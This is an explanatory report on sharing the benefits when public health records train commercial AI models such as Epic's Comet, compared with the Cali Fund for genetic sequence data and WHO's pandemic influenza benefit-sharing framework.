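# Benefit sharing when public health records train private AI models

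## What a model takes from health records and what can be given back

Benefit sharing means returning part of the value made from a resource, in money or in kind, to the people or bodies that supplied it. It now comes up whenever a company wants to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on a public health system's records, which patients and public staff produced during care. Using these records for anything other than care, such as research or AI training, is called secondary use, and it can make money for people who had no part in the care.

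An agreement between Cambridge University Hospitals, a public hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), and the AI company Sensyne Health is typical of such deals. The trust's *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment* says that it gave Sensyne non-exclusive access to three million de-identified records. De-identified records lack names and other direct identifiers, but they may still be personal data in law because people can sometimes be re-identified. The trust had already paid for its digital systems and for curating the data, so the company could start at once. Sensyne contributed its expertise in clinical AI.

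Afterwards the trust still has every record, and can offer the same three million to another company. Sensyne has whatever its analysis produced. If such a company trains a model, it also holds the weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and can copy and use them without the records. It can sell products built on them without going back to the hospital, unless the contract forbids it. Digital Health (2019) reported that Sensyne offered to pay two smaller trusts, George Eliot in Nuneaton and Wye Valley in Hereford, with a £2.5 million stake in the company at £1.75 a share, plus royalties on any discoveries.

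### Learning by predicting the next event

The American medical software company Epic Systems built Comet, one of the largest models of this kind, with Microsoft Research. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained it on the records of 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025).

Software first turns each patient's history into a string of tokens, short codes that stand for a diagnosis, a drug, a laboratory result or the passage of time. In the standard layout, which *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, demographic details come first and medical events follow in date order. The model starts with random weights. It takes in a patient's history up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then checks what actually came next in the record and adjusts the weights so that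 this event would have received a slightly higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the event at position $t$. After billions of such corrections the weights hold a detailed statistical picture of how illness and treatment tend to unfold.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that older medical models needed experts to label each stretch of a brain recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure". Next-event prediction needs no such labels, because the correct answer is whatever the record shows next. An archive of routine care can therefore be used for training as it stands, and a single model can serve many purposes.

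Comet generates many possible futures from a patient's history. If 12 of 60 futures include a stroke, the estimated risk is 20%. In predicting readmission within 30 days of discharge, Comet's largest version scored 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model built only for that task. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted as higher risk than one who wasn't. Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why.

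Their figures also help explain why companies want so many records. The best use of ten times more computing power was a model about 3.3 times larger, trained on about 3.3 times more tokens. The largest Comet model processed 1.7 trillion tokens during training, but the training set held only about 136 billion. It therefore went through the same histories about a dozen times, which suggests that new records are at least as scarce as computing power at that scale.

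A model with a billion weights at two bytes each takes up two gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. It contains no patient files, but traces of individuals can survive in it. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) prompted a model called EHRMamba2 with parts of real patients' histories, with the codes for a sensitive condition removed, and looked for that condition in the futures the model generated. Demographic details alone revealed almost nothing, and no prompt limited to them led the model to predict substance abuse in more than 30% of its futures. When the prompts included the first 50 codes of a record, 162 of them did.

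Many such predictions are sound inference. A doctor would also suspect HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. Others are harder to explain. When a prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the futures the model generated. Patients with rare diagnoses are at greater risk because few people share their diagnosis codes. The results are fairly reassuring for a typical patient, but they come from testing one model with prompts alone, and someone who has the model's weights can try many other methods.

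### Why this differs from selling a sample

Health records, unlike blood samples, aren't used up, so a hospital can license the same archive many times, but a company has little reason to come back once it has trained its model. As a result, the two sides tend to want different terms. Hospitals usually prefer non-exclusive deals, while start-ups may ask for a perpetual and irrevocable licence to the de-identified data, according to Foley & Lardner's *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations*.

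It is also hard to work out what any one supplier contributed. Suppose a model trained on hospital A's records alone would be worth £10 million, the same goes for hospital B, and a model trained on both would be worth £12 million. Taking either hospital away costs only £2 million, so payment by that measure would hand out £4 million and leave £8 million unassigned. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each supplier's added value over every order in which the suppliers could have joined:

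$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of $n$ suppliers, $S$ is any group of suppliers without supplier $i$, and $V$ is the value of a model trained on a group's data. Each hospital gets £6 million, with nothing left over.

An exact answer needs $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ contributors, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) points out. That would be 1,024 for ten hospitals and a 94-digit number for the 310 health systems behind Comet's data. To reduce the computing, the paper samples 64 random orders and uses smaller stand-in models.

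Training data attribution methods estimate how far each piece of training data influenced a model's output, and one proposed use is calculating royalties. The methods that need less computation avoid retraining the model. They estimate, from the finished model, how an output would change if one example had counted for less. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) calculates that doing this for 60 billion training sequences would take about a petabyte of storage, which a large AI company can afford. At the time, though, nobody had tested how accurate these estimates were for the largest models. The methods also typically need access to the model's internals, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes, so the company that would owe the royalties controls the measurements used to calculate them.

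A rougher alternative is to pay contributors according to the source and quality of their data. *ANML* (2026) distinguishes this from Shapley-style measurement, which identifies whose data mattered to the final model. Either method could work for dividing payments between hospitals, but payments to individual patients would be trivial. A $100 million royalty pool split equally among Comet's 118 million patients would give each about 85 cents.

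When a contract ends, a hospital can cut off access to its records, but the trained model still works. Lawyers at Foley Hoag, in *Critical considerations for AI model licensing agreements in healthcare*, compare data and models that have left a controlled environment to toothpaste out of the tube. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* advises companies that want to keep a trained model after termination to negotiate that right expressly, or be ready to destroy the data and perhaps retrain from scratch. Courts may reject some vendors' claim that a model is no longer tied to the data after training if the model still reflects sensitive patient information, and the findings of Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that it sometimes could.

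Outsiders will struggle to check any of this. Zable and Verhulst (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* that once data have been used in training, later use is difficult to trace, attribute or contest. A hospital therefore has most of its leverage before training starts, and afterwards can withhold only the data for the next version.

### Permission to use the records

Three kinds of rule decide whether a company may use a record. Consent requires the patient to agree first. Under an opt-out, the use goes ahead unless the patient objects. A purpose limit restricts what the holder may do with the records, however it obtained them. General-purpose models strain all three because developers now train them on clinical data that researchers collected decades ago for much narrower purposes, as Hanley and colleagues describe for brain recordings. Kennedys' *Training AI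 on health data* recommends that contracts name the permitted function, such as diagnostic support or commercial product development, and avoid catch-all clauses. A patient who opts out after training can keep their record out of the next training run, but the existing model's weights don't change. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the English campaign group medConfidential complains that researchers work around patients' choices. The post also criticises Foresight, a model trained on the records of England's population. None of these rules determines who gets the money, so a patient can agree to the use and receive nothing. Paying a royalty doesn't make an unlawful use lawful either.

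### Who has a claim

Patients have the most obvious claim, since the records describe their lives and they carry the privacy risk, but that claim has proved weak in court. The University of Chicago Medical Center, a not-for-profit hospital, gave Google the de-identified records of all its adult patients from 2010 to mid-2016, and one of them, Matt Dinerstein, sued both. According to Midpage's *Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2020), the judge found it plausible that the hospital had in effect sold the records, because it allegedly received a perpetual licence to Google's trained models. The court still rejected Dinerstein's demand for a royalty because he had shown no economic loss and no property interest in his health information. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because he had no standing to sue over records without identifying details, Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions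 Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) reported. The case binds no court outside the United States, but it suggests that patients will do better through collective arrangements than through individual lawsuits.

Clinicians contribute their judgement to health records, as well as entering the data. *Medical world models* (2026), a paper on models that simulate patients, describes the future found in these records as "not purely biological". A blood test, for example, is there because a doctor suspected something. Waxler and colleagues concede that when Comet flags a disease early, it may be picking up the tests that doctors were already ordering. Part of what a company sells to hospitals could therefore be their own doctors' judgement. But clinicians receive a salary for that work, so in practice their claim to a share of the benefits mostly merges with their employer's.

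Taxpayers funded the staff, care and computers behind public health records. In *Healthcare systems must get fair value for their data*, Bradley, Hemphill and colleagues (2022) warn that taxpayers may pay twice, once to develop a technology and again to use it. They cite an estimate of £5 billion for the market value of the NHS's data. In Liberman (2026), *Your medical records are becoming an AI gold mine. Who owns them?*, an article produced with the Israeli hospital Rambam, the hospital's director calls the information from medical encounters a major hospital's most valuable asset. In *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the cost of a project, which covers staff, governance and infrastructure, from the additional value of the data. A hospital that charges only for project costs receives nothing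 for that additional value.

Companies pay for the engineers and the computing, and they lose that money when a product fails. Bradley and colleagues accept that most ventures using health data will never make a profit. They sensibly suggest that the public's claim should depend on what the health service contributed. A company that built its product independently and only tests it in a hospital is free to negotiate its price, like a drug maker. If the health service put significant resources into the testing, or its data improved the algorithm, there is a case for some repayment.

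### Whether a good product is return enough

One answer to all these claims is that the public already gets its share when the product works. Training doesn't use up the records, so letting another company train on them costs little beyond staff time. Any fee or long negotiation may stop a tool that would have helped patients, and fees are hardest on small firms. Since most ventures earn nothing, a health service could spend more on pursuing royalties than it collects. If many companies can train on the same archive, competition should also hold prices down and pass much of the value to patients.

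Bradley and colleagues argue that a proprietary technology's potential to improve care is not enough to meet their test of public benefit, and they also want cost-free access or a share of revenue. They point to polling and interviews in which people broadly supported sharing data with companies, provided that private interests did not gain disproportionately. Zable and Verhulst, drawing on workshops with nineteen data specialists, warn that suppliers who see no return may start to close off access. This warning rests on expert opinion rather than a measured effect.

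A good product may well be enough of a return for the public if several companies train on the same records and compete to sell to the health service. But if one company holds the only model trained on an archive, nothing ties the model's price to what the public contributed, and the health service's bargaining power depends on how well the company could manage without the records.

### Forms of return

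The table below takes five forms of return from a list by Bradley and colleagues and adds published results. The drawbacks listed for equity, free products and shared ownership also come from Bradley and colleagues.

| Form | What the supplier receives | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | A payment for access | NHS Digital's charges for English hospital statistics | No gain if the product succeeds |
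| Royalty | A share of revenue from products | Sensyne's promise to the George Eliot and Wye Valley trusts | Nothing until something sells |
| Equity | Shares in the company | The same trusts' £2.5 million stake | Unappealing to established companies |
| Free or discounted product | Use of what the company built | DeepMind's eye-scan model at Moorfields Eye Hospital | Other hospitals may have to pay |
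| Published results | Findings that others can use | The Comet study's results on scale | No income for the supplier |
| Shared ownership of inventions | Part of a patent or other right | A trust that co-owns a test found in its records (hypothetical) | Costly and complicated |

A fee is certain and usually modest, while royalties and equity make the hospital share the company's risk. A share of profit is weaker than a share of revenue because it also depends on the company's costs. The return can also be access, as when Epic allows only health systems that contribute data to use Cosmos (the pooled records behind Comet) and the applications built on it.

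When benefits come from a trained model, the wording of the contract matters as much as the form of the benefit. A developer can adapt the model's weights into a second product that a royalty on "the product" may not cover, which is why Kennedys wants contracts to state who owns fine-tuned and derivative versions. A contract that gives a hospital free use of a model needs to state when that use ends, or that it has no end date. Foley & Lardner describe start-ups that offer hospitals a cheap or free trial in exchange for insights from their data. If the same contract grants a perpetual data licence, the company continues to benefit after the trial and the hospital's benefit have ended.

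## Payment for genetic data under the biodiversity convention

Since the 1990s, international law has dealt with a similar problem for plants, animals and microbes. Before then, a company could generally collect a plant abroad, develop a drug from it and owe the country of origin nothing. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that now has 196 parties, recognised each state's right to control access to the genetic resources on its territory. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

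Under the convention's system of access and benefit-sharing (ABS), those who get permission to use genetic material must share the benefits that result. ABS worked tolerably well for some physical samples but failed for genetic data in open databases. Countries set up a fund to repair that failure, and it had collected US$7,085 by October 2026.

### Permission, contract and checks abroad

Before starting work, a user must explain the purpose of the work to the providing country's government and get its permission, called prior informed consent. The user also needs a contract, called mutually agreed terms, that sets out what it may do with the material and what it owes in return. For example, a French cosmetics company that wants to study a Kenyan plant would apply to the Kenyan authorities for a permit and negotiate a contract with whoever controls the plant, which may be a local community.

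Under the 1992 treaty, once the company had the plant in a laboratory in Lyon, Kenya could do little if the company broke the contract or had never asked for a permit. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2014, therefore gave duties to the user's country as well. Kenya records its permit in an online clearing-house, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate, and France must make sure that companies on its territory followed Kenya's rules. To check this, European Union law requires researchers to declare compliance when they receive a grant and companies to declare it in the last stage of developing a product.

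The convention doesn't cover human genetic resources. Its governing body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), confirmed this in 1995, and countries repeated the exclusion when they adopted the Nagoya Protocol. A hospital therefore can't invoke access and benefit-sharing (ABS) law against an AI company that trains on its records. The law is still a useful model because it gives a public body that can bargain for everyone the right to refuse access. A state's claim also doesn't depend on proving a financial loss, whereas Matt Dinerstein's demand for a royalty on his Chicago hospital records failed partly because he hadn't shown one.

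### Two South African plants

Hoodia is a succulent that the San, indigenous peoples of southern Africa, chewed to hold off hunger on long hunts. In the mid-1990s South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without asking the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in the drug maker Pfizer. San organisations learned of the patent in 2001 and objected. In March 2003 the CSIR agreed to give the San 8% of the milestone payments it received during the product's development and 6% of its royalties once the product was on sale.

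The San never received any royalties. Pfizer withdrew in 2003. Unilever took over in 2004, planning to put hoodia into slimming foods, but gave up in 2008 because of doubts about safety and effectiveness. The San's trust received only its share of the milestone payments, a little over half a million rand, or somewhat under US$100,000. Other firms sold hoodia pills without any agreement with the San.

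The San would have received less than "6% of royalties" suggests, even from a successful product, because their share was 6% of what the CSIR received. If the CSIR had received a hypothetical 3% of sales, the San would have received 0.18% of sales, or US$180,000 on sales of US$100 million.

The agreement over rooibos tea did better. San and Khoi communities argued that the rooibos industry had grown out of their ancestors' knowledge of the plant, and after about nine years of talks they announced an agreement with the industry in November 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5% on the price farmers receive for the crop. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly US$700,000), which the San and the Khoi divided equally.

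The rooibos levy was easier to collect than the Hoodia royalty for several reasons. Rooibos was already sold around the world, so nobody had to wait for an invention to succeed. The crop passes through a small number of processors, which makes it easy to count, and South African law required companies to have a benefit-sharing agreement before they could get a permit to use the plant commercially. Most importantly, the industry needs a new harvest every year. However, the levy applies to the farm price, so it misses the value that brands and shops add later.

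The rooibos levy is charged on harvested tea, but a company that has trained a model on health records can keep using the model without collecting more records. A hospital that wants a similar levy would therefore have to charge for continued use of the model.

### How sequence databases bypass the contract

The Hoodia and rooibos agreements both concerned a plant that somebody had to grow or collect. Cheap gene sequencing reduced the need for a physical sample. Negotiators call genetic sequence data in databases "digital sequence information" (DSI), although they have never agreed on an official definition.

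Suppose a university scientist collects a microbe from a hot spring, with a permit that covers academic research. She sequences its genome and, as journals usually require, deposits the sequence in a public database. A detergent manufacturer on another continent searches the database for enzymes that survive hot water and finds a promising gene. It orders a synthetic copy, inserts the copy into industrial yeast and starts producing the enzyme. The manufacturer has never handled the microbe or signed anything, so officials in its own country have no foreign sample to check.

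The treaty's wording helped companies because it defines genetic resources as genetic *material* of actual or potential value, and users could argue that a text file of sequence data isn't material. Providing countries replied that the value had always been in the information. According to *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a study by Makowska-Curran (2026) of the London School of Economics (LSE), a country can exclude people from physical resources but largely can't exclude them from public sequence data. Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their national laws to sequences from their territory, but enforcement is weak in the global databases. Drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have used those databases free of charge, and many have made large profits, according to Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024). The same loophole affects the sharing of pathogens,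 which has its own agreements.

Under a stricter version of the old rule, it would be hard to trace each country's contribution to a product. The detergent company may compare ten thousand sequences from sixty countries and then design an enzyme that matches none of them. Working out what it owes each country would be much like working out each hospital's contribution to a trained model. Closing the databases would also do harm, including to scientists in poorer countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value*, a 2025 guide for companies, credits open sequence data with helping over 100 institutions develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments quickly.

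Countries decided in 2022 to keep genetic data open and collect money from the companies that profit from it. At COP16 in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, they agreed how this would work and created the Cali Fund to receive the payments.

### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

The fund replaces thousands of contracts with one yearly payment. It covers publicly available sequence data, except data already under a contract or another benefit-sharing treaty. The guide lists seven sectors that probably benefit from such data: pharmaceuticals; food and health supplements; cosmetics; animal and plant breeding; biotechnology; sequencing equipment and supplies; and information, scientific and technical services related to digital sequence information, including those that use AI.

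Under the convention, only large companies are expected to pay. A company counts as large if its average figures over the past three years meet two of three thresholds: assets of at least US$20 million, annual sales of at least US$50 million, and annual profit of at least US$5 million. Public databases, universities and public research organisations don't have to contribute.

A large company can choose between paying 1% of its annual profit and paying 0.1% of its annual revenue. A company that simply wants the lower bill would pay

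$$C = \min(0.01P,\ 0.001R)$$

where $P$ is profit and $R$ is revenue. The two options cost the same when profit is exactly 10% of revenue.

A drug company with sales of US$2 billion and a profit of US$300 million would pay 0.1% of its revenue, or US$2 million, because 1% of its profit would be US$3 million. If its profit fell to US$100 million the next year, it would switch to the profit option and pay US$1 million. If it made a loss, it would owe nothing under that option. Makowska-Curran found that 17% of eligible firms changed from one basis of payment to another between the three-year period used to test their size and 2023. Drug companies make steadier payments because most are profitable enough to prefer the revenue option.

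These rates apply to a company's whole business, regardless of which part uses genetic data. The formula is also attractive for trained models because nobody has to trace a product back to a sequence or calculate a Shapley value.

At least half of the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities, for needs that they identify themselves. In the example above, they would receive at least US$1 million of the company's US$2 million, before administrative costs. Most of the rest goes to developing countries for conservation, research and training.

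One possible criterion for dividing the money between countries is where the genetic data came from, which would reward suppliers. This would favor rich countries, which have sequenced far more of their own plants and animals. Makowska-Curran calculates that a formula using origin alone would send 47.8% of the money to a group made up mostly of developed Western economies and 6.4% to African states. Canada would become the largest net recipient. A fund for health records could similarly give the most money to hospitals with the best digital systems if it paid by volume.

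### What the fund could raise and what it has raised

Makowska-Curran went through company accounts and found 21,690 firms in 100 countries that meet the size and sector tests. The table shows what these firms would pay each year if all of them took part, and what they would pay at the level of voluntary uptake Makowska-Curran considers realistic. The sector amounts are calculated from the study's percentages.

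| Source of payments | Full participation | Realistic voluntary uptake |
|---|---|---|
| All seven sectors | US$3.6 billion | US$929 million |
| Pharmaceuticals | about US$950 million | about US$460 million |
| Information services and AI | about US$910 million | about US$100 million |

The average bill under full participation would be about US$166,000. The 100 largest contributors would supply 27.6% of the total, at nearly US$10 million each.

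The upper estimate looks fairly reliable as a calculation of what the rules imply. For Norway, Makowska-Curran's method gives US$24.7 million a year, almost the same as the US$24.8 million in a separate Norwegian study. The lower estimate depends on assumptions about how many companies will volunteer, and so far those assumptions look much too optimistic.

The fund began operating in February 2025. By October 2026 it had received US$7,085, according to an AFP report cited in EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). The money came from two British firms, TierraViva AI and Prozomix, and a Belgian one, E-BIOM. Two other businesses had pledged a further US$3,571.

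A company just large enough to be covered, with sales of US$50 million and a profit of US$5 million, would owe US$50,000 a year, about seven times what the whole fund had collected. The three contributors were therefore probably small firms that didn't have to pay, or larger ones that paid well below the suggested rates. Either way, almost none of the companies the fund was designed for had paid.

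Makowska-Curran warns that voluntary schemes start slowly and grow as more companies join, so estimates for a mature fund will be too high for its early years. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that the early receipts don't show whether the fund will succeed. Both points are reasonable, but if receipts grow slowly from this level, they will take a very long time to reach US$929 million a year.

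### Why companies have held back

The simplest reason for companies not to pay is that they don't have to. The COP16 decision says eligible companies *should* contribute, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, describes the decision's payment terms as indicative. Countries could make payment compulsory in their own laws, but Pakhi Das of the conservation group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country has passed a law even encouraging contributions or is considering one.

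A company that pays also gains little over competitors that don't. The databases stay open to everyone, so the drug company in the example could spend US$2 million a year while a rival used the same sequences without paying. Landry sees this as a reason for companies to hesitate. The guide lists a better reputation and secure future access to genetic data as benefits of paying, but a company that doesn't pay keeps its access too.

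Companies also worry about paying twice. A contributor that pays the full rate can get a certificate showing that it isn't expected to pay the multilateral system any more for that year's use of sequence data. The certificate doesn't bind Brazil or India, which have their own laws, and companies want national governments to recognise it. Their complaint is fair, because a company can hardly treat its payment as final while any country can still charge it again.

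The drug industry's objections go further. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) examines documents showing that the industry's international federation, the IFPMA, called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Guilherme Cintra, who works on innovation policy at the federation, told AFP that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how drug discovery uses data. He attributed the lack of payments to problems of design and implementation rather than weak commitment to biodiversity. The federation's position matters because drug companies supply half of the money in the LSE study's realistic scenario.

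The criticism of the payment formula has some merit. Suppose that only US$40 million of the drug company's US$2 billion in sales comes from products that used genetic data covered by the fund. Its US$2 million payment would be 5% of those sales, while a company whose products all used such data would pay 0.1%. Charging only for the relevant products would be fairer to the first company, but at the same rate it would pay just US$40,000, and somebody would have to decide which products count. That would bring back the tracing problem and give companies an advantage, because they know far more about their own research than any outsider does.

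Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India says some companies also want assurances about how recipients will spend the money. The fund already requires recipients to report on their results every year and has business representatives on its steering committee. According to the guide, over 90% of contributions will reach projects.

The main reason companies that depend heavily on sequence data have paid nothing seems to be that no law requires them to. Uncertainty over certificates also gives them a defensible reason to wait. None of these complaints explains the lack of payment, because companies could accept the formula, which costs them at most 0.1% of their revenue, and argue about the details later.

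### What the Yerevan conference settled

Governments discussed the fund again at COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Three days before the end, they had still not settled basic questions. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers whether the system should start at once or wait for more refined rules, and whether companies should be able to pay only on the products that use genetic data.

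The conference closed on 31 October after adopting nearly 50 decisions, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that countries approved all the major negotiating texts and described the fund as "nearly empty". The terms below come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision submitted by the conference's President, so the final wording may differ.

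The draft keeps the indicative rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. It postpones the argument over the payment base by ordering a study of other ways to pay, including one based on products and services. If countries provide the money, a new working group open to all of them would consider the study and make recommendations to COP18 in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028.

The draft supports the steering committee issuing certificates every year on a transitional basis, only to companies that pay at the indicative rates. The certificates' legal effect is still undecided. Countries would report what they would need to do to recognise a certificate in national law, and the committee would keep working on the wording and scope. The draft leaves national ABS laws unchanged, so a company that pays in 2027 could receive a certificate and still face a claim from Brazil. The worry about paying twice therefore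 remains.

The draft allows the fund to start distributing money before COP18 if it reaches US$150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected by October. Ignoring administrative costs, US$75 million of that sum would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of this share going to those in developing countries and countries with economies in transition. The governments of those countries would receive the other US$75 million. Of the governments' share, 20% would be divided equally, 10% according to national income, and 70% according to a measure of each country's importance for biodiversity. The allocation would not depend on where the data came from, which avoids the bias towards rich research countries that Makowska-Curran identified.

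The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, welcomed other results of the conference but warned that the system must not become a way to commercialise genetic resources from poorer countries without consent or fair sharing. In its statement, which appears in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the alliance asked for providing countries and communities to have a real say in how sequence data are produced and used. Money alone would not meet this concern, because even a full fund would pay communities for uses they had no chance to refuse.

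### AI services and trained models

The Cali Fund explicitly covers companies that sell AI services related to sequence data. They fall into the seventh sector, and those that are large enough should pay at the same rates as drug makers. Makowska-Curran expects most of them not to participate. Based on the study's totals, information and AI firms would pay about 11% of what they would owe under full participation, compared with nearly half for drug companies. The estimates leave out the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, because it isn't a party to the convention.

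The profit option also suits AI companies that are growing fast and losing money. A firm with US$200 million in assets and US$60 million in sales counts as large under the fund's tests, but if it makes a loss, it can choose to pay 1% of profit and owe nothing. It might spend years building a valuable model from public sequences before it owed a payment. A health system that copied the formula would do better to charge on revenue alone or set a minimum fee.

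It is hard to decide which general-purpose AI developers belong to the sector. A developer with US$20 billion in revenue may offer a model that can analyse genomes among hundreds of other tasks. If that makes it a DSI company, its contribution at 0.1% of revenue would be US$20 million; otherwise it would owe nothing.

A company can also profit from genetic data through a trained model, without using the data directly. In 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of a huge range of organisms. Anyone can download its weights. A biotechnology company could use such a model to design a new protein without using a sequence database, just as the detergent company could use a database without handling a microbe. A public research body that trains such a model is exempt from payment, so the fund would receive money only if the biotechnology company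 counted as a user of the data.

The COP16 decision covers both "direct and indirect" use of sequence data but defines neither term. Indirect use could include using a model trained on the data. If it does, the yearly charge would continue to apply for as long as the company stayed in business, however long ago the training took place. If it doesn't, companies could avoid the charge by using the model's weights instead of the sequence data. The Yerevan draft invites governments and companies to submit their views on what the phrase means and leaves the decision to the working group and COP18.

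## Influenza samples, vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

Makers of flu products have paid about US$350 million under a World Health Organization (WHO) benefit-sharing scheme, roughly 49,000 times what the Cali Fund had collected by October 2026. Countries negotiated the scheme after Indonesia stopped sending virus samples abroad.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

For decades, national laboratories sent flu samples to a WHO network free of charge. The network's reference laboratories worked out which strains were spreading, prepared viruses suitable for making vaccines and gave them to manufacturers, also free. No contract obliged the manufacturers to give anything back.

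By late 2006, H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infects humans, had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Around the start of 2007, the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, halted the supply of samples. She complained that poor countries gave their viruses away, companies turned them into vaccines, and rich countries bought up the limited supply at prices Indonesia couldn't pay. Indonesia also relied on the biodiversity convention's principle that states control their own genetic resources. It had a narrower grievance too, because WHO's 2005 guidelines told laboratories to get the originating country's permission before passing a virus on.

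Indonesia's refusal was risky. Without fresh samples, scientists elsewhere couldn't easily tell whether H5N1 was starting to spread between people or whether the trial vaccines still matched it, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from a missed warning. The same danger gave Indonesia leverage, and in May 2007 WHO's members agreed to negotiate new terms. The 2009 flu pandemic arrived during the negotiations, when rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework followed in May 2011. It set terms for every country that supplies a virus, but Indonesia got no royalty on the Australian vaccine.

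### How the flu framework works

The framework covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not ordinary seasonal strains. When a hospital finds a suspicious case, the country's flu laboratory sends a sample to one of the network's reference centres. A first standard contract governs transfers inside the network. Under it, neither the sender nor the recipient should seek patents on the material.

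Anyone outside the network who wants the virus must sign a second standard contract, with WHO. Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, explains that obligations differ for makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, makers of other products such as tests, and everyone else. Vaccine and antiviral makers choose at least two commitments from a menu in the contract, *SMTA 2*. One is to donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine to WHO in "real time", meaning as it leaves the factory rather than after richer customers' orders are filled. Others include reserving doses for WHO at an affordable price and licensing the technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Universities only have to consider contributing.

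Separately, companies that use the network pay an annual contribution. Together they owe half of the network's running costs. Those costs were about US$56.5 million in 2010, so the companies owe roughly US$28 million a year. WHO divides this amount among them broadly according to their sales of flu products. If the split were exactly proportional, a company with a tenth of those sales would pay US$2.8 million. Because the total is fixed, each extra contributor reduces what the others pay, which gives companies a reason to want their competitors to contribute too. About 70% of the money goes to preparing for a pandemic, through laboratories, surveillance and drug regulators, and WHO keeps the rest for responding to one.

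### Money received and vaccine promised

WHO began collecting payments from companies in 2012. *15 years of PIP implementation*, a 2026 anniversary summary, gives the US$350 million total and counts 86 countries that received support. Fourteen years at US$28 million a year would have produced US$392 million, so companies have paid almost 90% of what they were asked for, even though no national law enforces the charge.

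The number of contracts has also grown. WHO had signed 11 with vaccine and antiviral makers by June 2017, according to Access Accelerated's *NCD Resource Library*. The anniversary summary gives a total of more than 100 for all kinds of recipient. Most of the later contracts are with universities and other research bodies, which have to provide little in return, so the larger total is weaker evidence about vaccine supply than it seems.

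The manufacturers' contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and, as of December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits. If factories produced 2 billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO would receive about 220 million, some free and some at a reduced price. It has received none because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, and the framework did not cover COVID-19.

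There is good reason to doubt that all of these doses would arrive, because the contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. In 2021 India restricted vaccine exports during its own COVID-19 wave, which cut COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, off from its main supplier. A government could also block exports from a flu vaccine maker that intended to honour its contract. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes a review of each manufacturer's agreement at least every four years, which keeps the terms current but can't prevent an export ban.

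### Making a vaccine without the virus

The second contract applies to companies that receive physical material. The framework's definition covers patient specimens, viruses and genetic material extracted from them, but not sequence data. In 2013 Chinese scientists posted the sequence of H7N9, another bird flu, and researchers at the drug company Novartis and its partners built vaccine viruses from synthetic DNA before a sample had reached them. For COVID-19, Fletcher (2023), in *Pathogen Sharing*, counts 66 days from the online release of the coronavirus sequence to the start of vaccine production.

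A company that works this way may never have to promise WHO any doses. The annual contribution is harder to avoid because it depends on using the network, and a company that downloads a sequence still relies on the network's laboratories to find the virus and work out which strains matter. In 2019, countries closed a related gap by extending the contract to manufacturers that hire someone else to handle the virus, but they did not extend it to sequence data.

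### The share promised in the Pandemic Agreement

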